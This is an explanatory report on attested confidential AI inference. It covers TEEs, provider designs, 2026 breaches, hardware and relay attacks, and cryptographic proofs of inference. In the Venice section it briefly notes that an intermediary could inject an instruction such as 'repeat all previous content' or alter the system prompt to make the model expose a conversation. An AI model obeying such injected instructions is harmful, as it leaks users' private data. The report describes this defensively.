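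Few people do this reading professionally. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) looked at the software behind several attested services and found only one professional audit, a 2025 review by the security firm zkSecurity of dstack, a program that NEAR AI and Phala both build on. Volunteers and small companies do much of the rest. One of them, teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, has reviewed every software image NEAR AI has released since July 2026. A customer should ask who has reviewed the current version, because code can be open source without anyone having reviewed it.

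Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that hardware and cloud companies don't publish the code for parts of their low-level firmware. Attestation can show that this firmware is a known, genuine version, but outsiders can't inspect what it does.

### Giving keys only to attested machines

Attestation also lets the owner of a secret decide which machines may have it. Suppose Northlake, the imaginary developer, wants Calder to serve its unpublished model without being able to copy the weights. Northlake gives Calder the encrypted weights and keeps the key in a key broker, a service that releases keys under fixed rules. When Calder's machine starts, it sends the broker its attestation reports. The broker makes the same checks as the insurer's program and releases the key only if the measurements match software Northlake has approved.

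NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes this arrangement for companies that want to run a developer's model on their own machines. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a version that also encrypts the whole container image, so that the model is unreadable until it reaches an approved TEE. Developers have their own reasons to want this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that strongly recommends confidential computing for models whose theft would be dangerous.

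Calder's administrators control Kubernetes, so a container's Kubernetes identity isn't enough to decide whether it may have a password, though many organisations use it that way. An administrator could start a modified serving engine under the approved engine's name, and it would receive a valid token. The token shows which name the control plane gave the container, but not what code is inside. Northlake's broker would refuse the modified engine because the engine's measurement would be wrong.

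Confidential containers combine the two systems. Kubernetes still controls when and where a container starts, but the container runs inside a confidential virtual machine. A small program in that machine enforces a list of permitted images and commands. If an administrator tells Kubernetes to open a command shell in the container, the program blocks the request. The list is part of the measurement, so the administrator can't loosen it without failing the next check. Administrators can still stop the service at any time. Cohere uses this method, and its security documentation lists the Kubernetes control plane among the components that a customer doesn't have to trust.

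A customer that runs its own model on rented GPUs can use a key broker to protect its weights and documents from the cloud company. It should run the broker somewhere the cloud company doesn't control, because the company could read the keys from the broker's memory if the broker ran on an ordinary virtual machine in the same cloud.

Key release alone does not protect the people who send prompts. Northlake might approve an engine that secures the weights but logs every letter. Red Hat therefore argues that attestation has to be mutual, with both the model's owner and the data's owner checking the machine.

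### What four designs let a customer verify

Companies use similar language for services that give customers very different amounts of evidence. The four designs below are all meant to keep prompts inside a TEE.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that need a larger model than the user's Apple device can run. The device can check a server's measurement against Apple's public log of server images before sending anything. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's network address from the server. But outsiders can't rebuild the images because part of the source code is unpublished, and verifying the servers depends entirely on Apple's own chips and certificates.

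**OpenPcc**, a research prototype from June 2026, uses Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, so its chip makers are independent of whoever runs the service. It is separate from Confident Security's OpenPCC, which Mortensen (2025) announced in *Introducing OpenPCC*. The customer's program checks the signature on an Intel token, the machine's configuration and the encryption key. The software image has no command shell or remote login. It erases the prompt and its KV cache entries before the response leaves the machine, so a customer who has verified the image also has evidence about data retention.

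*OpenPcc* grades seven designs on seven properties and gives full marks on all of them only to its own. The grades call for some caution because, for example, the table credits Google with keeping the hardware's root of trust separate from the service's operator, while the text contradicts this. The prototype may also check less than the design requires, since the only CPU measurement named in the paper's list of implemented checks is MRTD, which covers the virtual firmware. A program that checked nothing else would accept a modified serving engine. Anyone who builds on the prototype should confirm that it compares the other registers too.

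**Anthropic's trusted virtual machines** are a design that Anthropic published with Pattern Labs in June 2025. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* says the company is researching and building the technology, partly to secure its model weights. In the design, letting customers check the software is optional. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that without this check, the data may still be confidential, but the customer has to trust the model's owner. A version that leaves it out might protect Claude's weights very well and still give customers no new evidence.

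Cohere's Model Vault is a commercial service that gives each customer its own machines. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere added an encrypted version on 16 September 2026 at no extra charge. The customer's proxy encrypts each prompt with a key that exists only inside the TEE, so Cohere's load balancer handles only encrypted text. Kerner found it unclear whether verification happened once or on every request. Cohere's documentation now specifies a check in every session and, with each response, a certificate that the customer's software can examine.

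At launch, Cohere still planned to publish the full serving stack. Its documentation now describes the code as open source and reproducibly built. A customer can test this by rebuilding one release, or paying someone to do it, and comparing the measurements. Cohere also supplies the proxy that does the checking, so the customer should review that program and control when it updates.

| Design | What the customer can verify | What it leaves to trust |
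|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | That the server runs an image from the public log | Apple's chips and certificates, and the unpublished source code |
| *OpenPcc* | Hardware, software and key, with source code it can rebuild | Intel, NVIDIA and the completeness of the prototype's checks |
| Anthropic's trusted virtual machines | Nothing yet | Anthropic and its clouds, as with any ordinary API |
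| Cohere's Model Vault | Hardware, software and key in each session, against published releases | The chip makers, closed firmware and any release that nobody has reviewed |

### How much speed it costs

The most detailed measurements come from *OpenPcc*. The researchers ran Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, in vLLM 0.8.5 on one 80 GB H100 PCIe GPU, inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. They sent prompts of 32 to 1,024 tokens in batches of up to 64 and asked for 128 tokens in reply. For comparison, they ran the same system with the TEE protections off.

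| Measure | Typical overhead (median) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first token | 6.73% | Under 1% for the largest workloads, 28.9% for the smallest |
| Speed of the remaining tokens | 3.78% | Slightly faster in two cases, because of noise |

The large percentages are for short prompts, where the delay is tiny. The shortest median wait for a first token in the tests was 35.6 milliseconds with protection and 31.1 without. The insurer's summary of about 400 tokens would take between four and five seconds at the prototype's normal speed, and a 3.78% slowdown would add less than a fifth of a second.

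A full attestation took about 2.03 seconds, or 3.3 seconds the first time. The customer doesn't have to wait that long for every request, because the token remains valid for five minutes. If *N* requests share one token, the average cost per request in milliseconds is

2,032 / *N* + 1.53,

where 1.53 is the time the customer's program needs for its own checks. With 100 requests the average is about 22 milliseconds, and with 1,000 it is under four. A customer that sends one letter an hour would pay the full two seconds each time, which hardly matters for a batch of letters but would annoy someone using a chat window.

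The gateway slowed the prototype far more than the encryption did. With 64 long prompts at once, vLLM generated about 63 tokens per second for each request on its own, but only about 26 behind the gateway, even with the protections off. A confidential service may therefore be slow for reasons other than the TEE.

These figures may not apply to the largest models. Llama 3 8B fits on one GPU, but a model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs several, and the connections between them also need protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave those connections outside the scope of their design. The researchers also ran the client, gateway and model on one physical machine, which removed network delays. A customer can get a better estimate by sending its own prompts to a provider's ordinary and confidential endpoints, if the provider offers both for the same model.

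### Who offers attested inference now

In May 2025, anyone who wanted to send prompts from a laptop to an attested GPU had to write much of the software. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes how a Stanford group built its own protocol for an H100 and an AMD processor because it couldn't find ready-made code. Several companies now supply both the service and the program that checks the attestation, but the largest model developers have been slow to do the same.

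In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed four large providers in September. Neither Amazon Bedrock nor Google's Vertex AI offered inference inside a TEE through its API, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented such a service. Amazon and Google both sell TEEs as infrastructure, so Ansari attributes the gap to product decisions rather than missing technology. That explanation is fair for smaller models, but the unanswered questions about models spread over many GPUs may explain some of the delay.

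OpenAI has since introduced a service called Private Inference, at its developer conference on 29 September, and on 25 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test with a small group of business customers, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*. OpenAI says the service runs in attested environments whose security others can verify. It is still in alpha, with no general release date, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not published a price. A customer invited to join should ask whether it will get the raw reports and the reference values, and whether anyone outside OpenAI can read the source code. Without those, it would have only OpenAI's word that the attestation succeeded.

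Anthropic announced a different kind of privacy scheme in September. According to 凤凰网, the scheme stores retained data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's keys, and sends misuse alerts directly to the customer. This helps with retention, but it isn't attested inference because it provides no evidence about who can read a prompt during processing.

Smaller companies mostly offer open-weight models. Phala's *Private Inference* lists services from Tinfoil, NEAR AI, Privatemode, Fortanix, Chutes and 0G alongside its own, with models such as GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 27B. Miller estimates that TEE-based providers handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day. Phala accounted for much of that share until 11 November, when OpenRouter stopped sending it traffic after the breach mentioned earlier.

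Buying from one of these companies doesn't guarantee that anybody checks the attestation. Phala tells developers that their existing code will work if they change one web address, and that they can save a receipt number when they need proof. A customer that does only this gets evidence after it has sent its prompt. To protect the prompt, it has to run a program that checks the machine before sending. Agar's *Private AI inference* describes end-to-end encryption at Chutes as optional and limited to eligible workloads, so a customer there has to switch it on and confirm that its model qualifies.

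A customer can also rent a confidential virtual machine with a suitable GPU and run an open-weight model itself. Google Cloud publishes software for this that checks the server's attestation while setting up the encrypted connection, which confirms that the customer's application is talking to the approved program. The customer chooses the software, builds the image and computes the reference values itself, so it doesn't have to rely on an inference provider for any of them. It also has to secure and update the serving engine. For the insurer, which needs competent summaries more than the best available model, Cohere's service or an open-weight model from one of the smaller companies would probably be easier. A customer that needs Claude can't yet buy it with attestation that it can check itself, and one that needs OpenAI's models has to get into the test.

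## What a valid attestation does not prove

In November 2026, attackers gained access that let them read prompts at Phala and NEAR AI, two companies that sell inference inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). They did not break the hardware at either company. Attestation is evidence of which software a machine loaded. Prompts can still leak through flaws in that software, through the systems around it, or by being sent to a different machine. Even Ghanem and Al-Bander, whose audit scheme gives attested evidence its top grade, warn that attestation does not show the code behaved correctly.

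### Protection that nobody switched on

Phala runs only inference based on trusted execution environments (TEEs), but Miller reports that the server breached in November was in a developer bypass mode. The attacker also had to get past Phala's outer defences, and did so through its monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect. According to Kang, the attacker could then read inference requests even though the hardware worked as designed. Miller thinks the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

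Outsiders had already warned of similar problems. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had reported that production traffic was passing through Phala software left in a bypass mode. In May, Miller's public registry of attested services, *Is private inference real yet?*, reported that every Phala model on a gateway called RedPill ran on a development version of the operating system, which let the operator log in remotely. In August, Juraj Bednar, who wrote a program for encrypting prompts to an AI service called Venice, found another development version on a gateway that Phala runs for Venice. His article, *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, adds that someone could have installed a remote-login key there without the attestation revealing it. The attacker may not have used these weaknesses, but these reports gave customers good reason to ask questions months before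 the breach.

A development system can produce a valid attestation. A program that checks only for a valid signature and a known hash will accept it, so the customer has to find out what each hash identifies and reject development versions.

Management systems outside the TEE can also change what runs inside it. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes an attack that used a flaw in the company's cloud API to add a malicious script to some customers' confidential virtual machines. The script may have read customers' secrets after the machines decrypted them. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) dates the attack to 31 May and 1 June and says the company undid every unauthorised change. According to the registry, the measurement on Phala's machines includes these start-up scripts, so a key broker run by the customer should have detected the change and withheld the secrets.

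### A flaw in the approved software

At NEAR AI, the weakness was in SGLang, the serving engine running inside the TEE. SGLang has a management route for replacing a model's weights while running. The route can execute data it receives as code, so operators are supposed to protect it with an administrator password. Miller found that NEAR AI's configuration never set one. The company relied on its own proxy to keep outsiders away from the route, and a bug in that proxy let an attacker through between 6 and 8 November.

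NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the attacker could have watched requests on one inference server on 8 November, including requests in confidential mode. From there the attacker reached other systems and took the account details of about 100 users, along with the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents that ran outside the TEE. NEAR AI revoked two customers' API keys that had appeared in logs, fixed SGLang on all its servers and reported the flaw to the SGLang project.

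Attestation would not have warned customers about the attacker's code, because the machine measures software as it loads and this code arrived later. The measurement therefore stayed the same. A fresh nonce would have shown only that the report was new.

The best protection is to put less software inside the TEE. An engine that always serves the same model doesn't need a route for replacing the weights, and if it can't open connections to other systems, an intruder can do less with it. Removing components also shrinks the trusted computing base (everything that has to work correctly for the prompt to stay private) and leaves reviewers less code to read. But popular serving engines are large partly because they support many models and run them fast, so a smaller engine may be slower or support fewer models.

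### Data outside the encryption

Venice offers encrypted inference on machines run by NEAR AI and Phala. To receive an encrypted answer, the customer's program sends a public key with the prompt. The key travels in a header outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrites that header every time. A dishonest employee or an intruder on that server could substitute their own key, and the TEE would encrypt the answer for them instead of the customer.

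Miller credits the discovery to a security researcher, KTibow, who added on 25 November that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction such as "repeat all previous content", which would expose the rest of the conversation as well. Miller does not report that anyone exploited either weakness.

A customer could check the machine thoroughly, encrypt the prompt with the right key and still have the answer intercepted this way. Putting the customer's key inside the encrypted request, where Venice's server can't change it, fixes this. A customer should also ask which other fields an intermediary can read or alter. An intermediary that can alter the system prompt can change the model's instructions.

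### Checks that leave something out

Kang's research group audited six TEE-based inference systems in *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior* and found nine kinds of failure that kept recurring. Kang gives three examples, which could look like this at Calder, the invented provider:

- **The wrong model passes.** Calder's engine has the expected hash, but it loads whatever weights file it finds.
- **Nobody checks the generation settings.** Calder runs the right model but cuts answers short or reduces its reasoning effort, and the insurer gets worse summaries.
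- **The CPU and GPU evidence isn't tied to the same inference.** Calder presents a report from an idle, protected GPU while an ordinary one does the work.

Something like the first case happened in May. *Is private inference real yet?* reports that a checking program that compared model names caught NEAR AI's service answering a request for DeepSeek-V3.1 with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. NEAR AI may simply have redirected requests for a model it no longer offered, but it made the switch silently.

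The program that verifies an attestation may also be faulty. The registry reported in May that Phala's verifier read tokens from Intel's and NVIDIA's online services without checking their signatures, so it would have accepted forged ones. The registry's own daily tests inherited the fault.

When a prompt passes through several machines, the customer may depend on each machine to check the next. Bednar found that the gateway on Venice's route recorded whether this check passed but continued even if it failed. The measured claims also didn't cover the serving software or the model weights.

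Large companies make similar mistakes. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits describes its review of the system Meta built to run AI on WhatsApp messages. The review found 28 issues, eight of them serious enough that an attacker might have bypassed the system's privacy guarantees. Trail of Bits' first lesson is never to trust data that the measurement doesn't cover. For example, an operator can change an unmeasured settings file without changing the hash.

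### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Two machines running the same software have the same measurement, so a customer that checks only the measurement can't tell them apart. Some protocols send attestation evidence in place of the certificate that normally identifies a server. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) shows that, with these protocols, an attacker can divert a connection to a different server. The prompt may still be safe if that server is also a sound TEE running the approved software, but not if the attacker owns the server and can break into its TEE.

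In a relay attack, the attacker passes on a genuine TEE's evidence and then receives the customer's data, as the intruder in Calder's gateway did. Sardar's team used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the team tested seven ways of binding evidence to a connection and that none prevented relay attacks. The affected systems include Meta's WhatsApp service and Edgeless Systems' product Contrast.

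Van Lare (2026) explains in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that in the vulnerable designs, the TEE produces its evidence while the two computers are still setting up the connection. The key that will encrypt the data doesn't exist yet, so the evidence can't refer to it. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but Sardar reaches a similar conclusion. In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, he recommends binding the evidence to a value derived from the finished connection's keys.

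CVE-2026-33697, a vulnerability in the confidential computing system Cocos AI, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as vulnerable, on both Intel and AMD hardware.

The insurer's check in the previous section compared a hash of the machine's public key with the signed report. Sardar (2026) warns that this kind of binding gives no protection if anyone outside the TEE has the private key, perhaps because the operator supplied it or a software flaw leaked it. The check should still work if the approved software creates the key inside the TEE and never releases it, so the insurer needs somebody to read the source code and confirm that it does this.

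A customer that uses an ordinary encrypted connection needs evidence about that specific connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes TLSLatch, a system that provides it. When a connection starts, the server sends a temporary public value. TLSLatch puts a hash of that value in the evidence, and the customer's program compares it with a hash of the value it received, so evidence from another connection won't match. The service's software doesn't have to change, which could make TLSLatch easier to adopt.

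Even with perfect binding, an attestation doesn't show where the machine is. *Mind the Gap*, by the blockchain research company Flashbots, argues that attestation needs a second source of trust, the datacentre's operator, because a server in somebody's basement can produce a valid report.

### Opening the machine

Location matters because someone who can open a server may be able to defeat its TEE. Researchers published three such attacks in 2025 and a fourth in September 2026. All four require a device connected to the server's memory modules.

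| Attack | TEEs affected | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | The key that signs attestation reports |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Secrets from protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Secrets from protected memory, including the signing key on Intel machines |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | A way to feed old encrypted data back to the processor |

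DDRop requires control of the server, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). This requirement does little to reassure a customer worried about its provider, which may already have that control.

Stealing a signing key does the most damage, because the thief can use it to sign reports for a computer with no working TEE. Customers' programs will accept those reports until the chip maker learns of the theft and revokes the key. After WireTap, Phala told the operators of its SGX machines to stand down and sped up its move to TDX and NVIDIA's protected GPUs. TEE.fail then worked against TDX. A protected GPU doesn't solve the problem, since in the usual design the prompt passes through the CPU's memory first.

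Intel and AMD responded that their TEEs are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that a fix would require new hardware. With a given key, the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way, and TEE.fail and Battering RAM exploit that pattern. An older consumer version of SGX varied its encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

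Chip makers offer ways to show who manages a machine. Intel lets an owner sign a certificate containing a machine's identifier, and AMD gives registered cloud companies their own signing keys. Sakurai proposes a method that works with both makers' chips. The organisation managing the machines signs a certificate for each processor's unique ID, and the customer's program compares that ID with the one in the attestation evidence. In tests, this added about five milliseconds to a check. The method would catch a report forged with a key stolen from an outside machine, because the report would trace back to a processor the organisation hasn't certified. It offers no protection if the attacker can access the organisation's own machines.

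Machines at the largest clouds are hard to access physically. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric access control and six layers of physical security at a Google datacentre. But the equipment for the TEE.fail attack cost only about $1,000, and a provider that owns its servers can open them whenever it likes. A customer that wants protection from the provider itself should choose one that rents its machines from a large cloud, and ask for evidence that the machines are in that cloud's datacentres.

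Side-channel attacks can work without opening the machine. An operator who can't read protected memory may still learn something from how long a calculation takes or which memory addresses it uses. Chip makers fix some of these leaks with firmware updates and leave others to programmers, who have to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secret data. When an answer arrives a few words at a time, the sizes of the encrypted messages may also give clues about the text. A provider can hide the sizes by padding the messages to a standard length.

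### Reviewers, rewards and public records

When a company publishes its code, outsiders can find flaws before attackers do. This almost worked at NEAR AI. In August, the volunteer reviewers at teemoon noted that SGLang's management routes required no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. The password was still missing in November. As teemoon later acknowledged, its audits had "recorded the open door" but missed both steps of the attack. A review helps only if the provider acts on it, so a customer should ask for the provider's replies as well as the reviewer's findings.

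Several reviews may all miss the same flaw. According to Miller, four volunteer reviews of the Venice code since March missed the problem with the header, including one of his own and two by Bednar. If each review had an independent 50% chance of finding it, all four would miss it only one time in 16. More likely, each had a lower chance or they were all looking for the same kinds of problem. Another review of the same type would probably add less than hiring somebody to attack the service.

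Bug bounties encourage outsiders to try such attacks by paying them for reporting flaws. Miller knows of no private inference provider with a bounty that covers this software. Professional audits are also rare and don't find everything. Three months after Trail of Bits described its WhatsApp review, SC Media listed the same system among those vulnerable to Sardar's attack.

Public logs let a customer that saved no attestation reports find out later which software was running on a given day. The registry adds a daily test by an outsider. In May, only one of 22 models and routers passed every automated check, but some of the others had timed out or no longer existed. The registry also gave NEAR AI the better of its two grades, provided the customer used a strict checking program. That grade reflected how openly NEAR AI managed changes to its software and did not protect customers from an undiscovered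 flaw six months later.

### Proving what the software can do

Reviews and tests cover some of the ways a program can behave. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every way it can behave, within a precise model of the program and its surroundings. In December 2026 Kang presented Confine, which applies this approach to inference in two designs:

- **Verity** is a service built for verification that runs Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. The proof shows that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and returns through that customer's encrypted channel. Verity also verifies how the service reuses private memory, so one customer's data can't affect another's answer.
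- **Bastion** starts with an existing program, llama2.c, which runs Llama 2 models in under a thousand lines of code. The proof shows that the compiled program can't create, change or delete files, and can write output only to one private channel. This holds for any weights in the layout of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Bastion's guarantees concern privacy, so they don't establish that the answers are correct.

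Bastion's proof rules out hidden logging by llama2.c, and attestation then shows the customer that the machine loaded that exact program. If a provider could prove the same about its own engine, customers would have much better reason to believe its zero data retention (ZDR) promise.

Both projects are a long way from the systems most customers use. The main difficulty is the software. A commercial engine is harder to verify because it serves many requests at once, spreads a model over several GPUs, depends on closed drivers and changes often. Each change may require redoing part of the proof. Model size matters less. The largest models have hundreds to thousands of times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B, but Bastion's proof covers any weights of the right layout. A proof also depends on its assumptions. If it assumes that the TEE keeps memory secret, an attack like TEE.fail makes that assumption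 false.

Attestation itself is closer to wide use. Ansari estimates that the large providers could comply if a regulator required attested inference within two or three years.

### How much confidence is justified

Sceptics can argue that a TEE is weakest against the provider, the party it is meant to restrain. The provider chooses the software, controls the network and often owns the building, while the chip makers' security guarantees don't cover physical attacks. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) adds that attestation shifts the customer's trust to the chip maker's keys, firmware and resistance to side channels. Attestation also ties the customer to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, on which large developers run many of their models. A service marketed as private may also attract prompts that customers would never have sent to an ordinary API. If its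 protection fails, those customers could be worse off than they would have been without a TEE.

The advocates' best argument is that attestation improves on what most customers have now. *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, an essay about the companies that issue website certificates, describes a shift from putting policy in a written promise to building it into the mechanism itself. An ordinary provider can start logging every prompt by changing one setting, and customers will not see the change. To do the same with a properly checked TEE, the provider has to change the measured software, exploit a flaw in it or attack the hardware. All of these are harder than changing a setting, and changing the measured software leaves evidence. Bednar, who listed many of Venice's gaps, still concluded that its attestation gave him "substantially more evidence" than an ordinary provider's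 promise not to log.

The advocates have the better case for most customers, as long as those customers do the checking. The incidents at Phala and NEAR AI are serious, but they don't show that attested services leak more often than others. These companies publish much of their code, which makes flaws easier to find, and ordinary hosts were breached that autumn too. For the insurer, the most likely dangers are careless logging and a curious employee, and a well-run TEE protects against both. A company whose prompts would be worth millions to the provider or a government should take the sceptics more seriously and consider running the model on its own machines.

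### Questions about the customer's own request

A provider may have a valid attestation for one machine and send the customer's prompts through another. The customer should therefore ask about the whole route of a real request made with its production endpoint and settings.

| Question | Answer that leaves a gap |
|---|---|
| Who checks the machine before our prompt leaves our network? | "Our gateway does", with no evidence that the customer can check itself |
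| What happens if any machine on the route fails a check? | The service records the failure and carries on |
| Which parts of the request and answer can an intermediary read or change? | A reply that covers only the prompt |
| Can anyone log in to the measured system or change it while it runs? | "Only our engineers" |
| Does the evidence cover the weights, the generation settings and the GPU that did the work? | It covers only the serving engine |
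| Where does the private key come from, and what ties the evidence to our connection? | The operator supplies the key, or the evidence would be equally valid on another connection |
| Whose building is the machine in, and how can we verify that? | The provider's own, or an address with no signed evidence |
| Who has reviewed the version now running, and what did you fix? | A report on an older version |

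The customer can test its checking program without the provider's help. An engineer saves a genuine set of evidence and makes altered copies, perhaps with an old nonce, the wrong model hash, a GPU report from another session or a token with an invalid signature. The program should reject every altered copy and send no prompt. If it accepts any, the customer should fix or replace the program before sending anything confidential.

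## Proofs of individual computations without trusted hardware

If a customer doesn't trust chip makers, the provider has to supply evidence about the calculation itself. It can prove mathematically that a particular model produced the answer, return some of the model's internal numbers for the customer to test, or record its intermediate results and let someone recompute a random part of them. A full proof is the strongest evidence but takes the most computation.

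### Proving the whole calculation

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Here, the statement is that certain weights turn this prompt into this answer, and the weights are the secret. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe three main ingredients:

1. The provider commits to its weights by publishing a short fingerprint of them. It also commits to the intermediate values of each calculation, so it can't change any of these numbers later.
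2. Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, and each entry in the result is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets the customer check a huge sum by asking a few random questions.
3. Some steps don't reduce to simple sums. For these, the provider proves that every pair of input and output it used appears in a fixed table.

A small example shows how sumcheck works. The provider claims that *f*(*x*, *y*) = 2 + 3*x* + *y* + *xy* adds up to 17 over the four cases where *x* and *y* are 0 or 1. It sends *g*(*x*) = 5 + 7*x*, which should be the sum over both values of *y*. The customer confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 17, then picks a random *x*, say 10, where *g* equals 75. The provider sends *h*(*y*) = 32 + 11*y*, which should be *f*(10, *y*). The customer confirms that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 75, then picks a random *y*, say 4, where *h* equals 76. Finally, the customer uses the provider's commitment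 to check that *f*(10, 4) is 76.

If the provider had claimed 18, it would have needed a false *g*. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false *g* almost certainly gives the wrong value at a random *x*. The provider would then have to send a false *h* as well, and the last check would expose it. The method saves nothing on four terms, but a sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds. In practice, the provider's software derives the random numbers by hashing the proof so far, so the customer doesn't have to take part.

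Only the provider needs the weights. If they are public, the customer can compute their expected fingerprint from the developer's files. For a closed model, a matching fingerprint shows only that the provider used the same weights as before.

Proofs have become much faster. In 2024, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer this way would take 18 days, because each token needs its own pass. Newer systems avoid most of that work by proving all the tokens of a finished answer together. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one such system and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve.

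| System | Model | Proving speed on one GPU | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 111 tokens per second, in batches | About 18.8 MB | Yes |

Sable's proof costs about 6.4 cents and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer. About 19,000 proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct the model's weights, so the system suits only open-weight models for now.

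A valid proof rules out even a lightly compressed substitute model, which black-box tests often miss. The customer should still check what the proof covers. A Sable proof covers every token, the random choices between tokens and the decision to stop. A FlashProve proof covers only one generated token by default. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and it would accept an answer the provider had cut short.

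Both systems prove calculations with whole numbers, so the provider has to serve an integer version of the model. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the usual 16-bit version on the most likely next token only 86.3% of the time. On two Qwen3 models, scores fell by at most 1.6 percentage points on the MMLU knowledge test and 1.7 on a set of mathematics problems. A customer should therefore test and approve the integer version. *FlashProve-Next*, by an independent researcher, aims to prove answers from ordinary serving software instead, but one proof for the very small Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds of GPU time.

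### Returning the model's hidden states

Hidden states are the lists of numbers a model computes on the way to choosing each token. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SVIP*, use them as a signature that a cheaper model should be unable to produce. Their scheme needs a platform that the customer trusts, such as the marketplace where it found the provider:

1. The platform trains small networks that turn the promised model's hidden states for a prompt into a label. The correct label depends on the prompt and a secret.
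2. The platform gives the customer the secret and the provider a scrambled version of it.
3. The provider runs the prompt through the model, combines the hidden states with the scrambled secret, and returns about 4 KB of numbers with the answer.
4. The customer's software turns those numbers into a label. It also computes the correct label from the prompt and the secret, and accepts the answer if the two are close.

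The scheme works only for models whose weights the platform can obtain, because the platform needs them for training. The customer needs about 1.4 GB of memory for the small networks. For Llama-2-13B, the check takes the provider 0.0017 seconds and the customer 0.0056 seconds, while just verifying a zkLLM proof for the same model takes almost four seconds.

Sun and colleagues tested SVIP on five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters. It wrongly rejected 3.0 to 4.4% of honest answers and wrongly accepted fewer than 3% of answers from smaller models. A customer can make both errors very rare by judging the provider on 30 or more prompts.

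The check needs the secret because, without it, a provider could calculate numbers that passed 99.9% of the time and never run a model. Even then, a provider that sees several hundred prompts under one secret can train an adapter that makes a small model's hidden states look right, so the platform has to keep changing the secret. A provider can also pose as a customer to collect secrets and learn to unscramble them. Unscrambling never worked with 10,000 examples, but it succeeded 60 to 92% of the time with a million.

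Because the hidden states come from the prompt, a provider could cheat more simply by running the promised model once on the prompt and letting a cheaper one write the answer. The main accuracy tests also used substitutes of at most seven billion parameters, so they provide little evidence of whether the method would detect a quantised copy of the promised model.

### Recording everything and checking a sample

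Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, present AFTUNE, which audits fine-tuning as well as inference. For inference, it works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the model's weights in advance.
2. It divides the model's layers into blocks. While answering, it saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the customer their hashes.
3. The customer later picks a block at random.
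4. A verifier loads that block's weights and saved input, checks their hashes, recomputes the block and compares the result with the saved output.

Recording slowed Qwen3-14B by 7 to 15% and used roughly 1 to 3 MB of storage per request. Each check took 18 to 27 seconds.

If the weights are secret, AFTUNE's verifier runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the provider's CPU, so AFTUNE still relies on the chip maker. If the weights are public, the customer or its auditor can recompute the block on its own machine and needs no trusted hardware.

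*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither a TEE nor giving the customer the whole model. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of the computation. The customer picks one output value at random and checks it against the values and weights that feed into it, then picks one of those values and repeats the check, working back to the input. Proving takes milliseconds, and the tests included Llama-2-7B. However, the method is meant to catch models that behave very differently from the promised one. Several obvious ways of forging the committed values failed in experiments, but nobody has proved that a cleverer forgery would fail too. Each check also reveals some of the weights.

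#### How many checks are enough?

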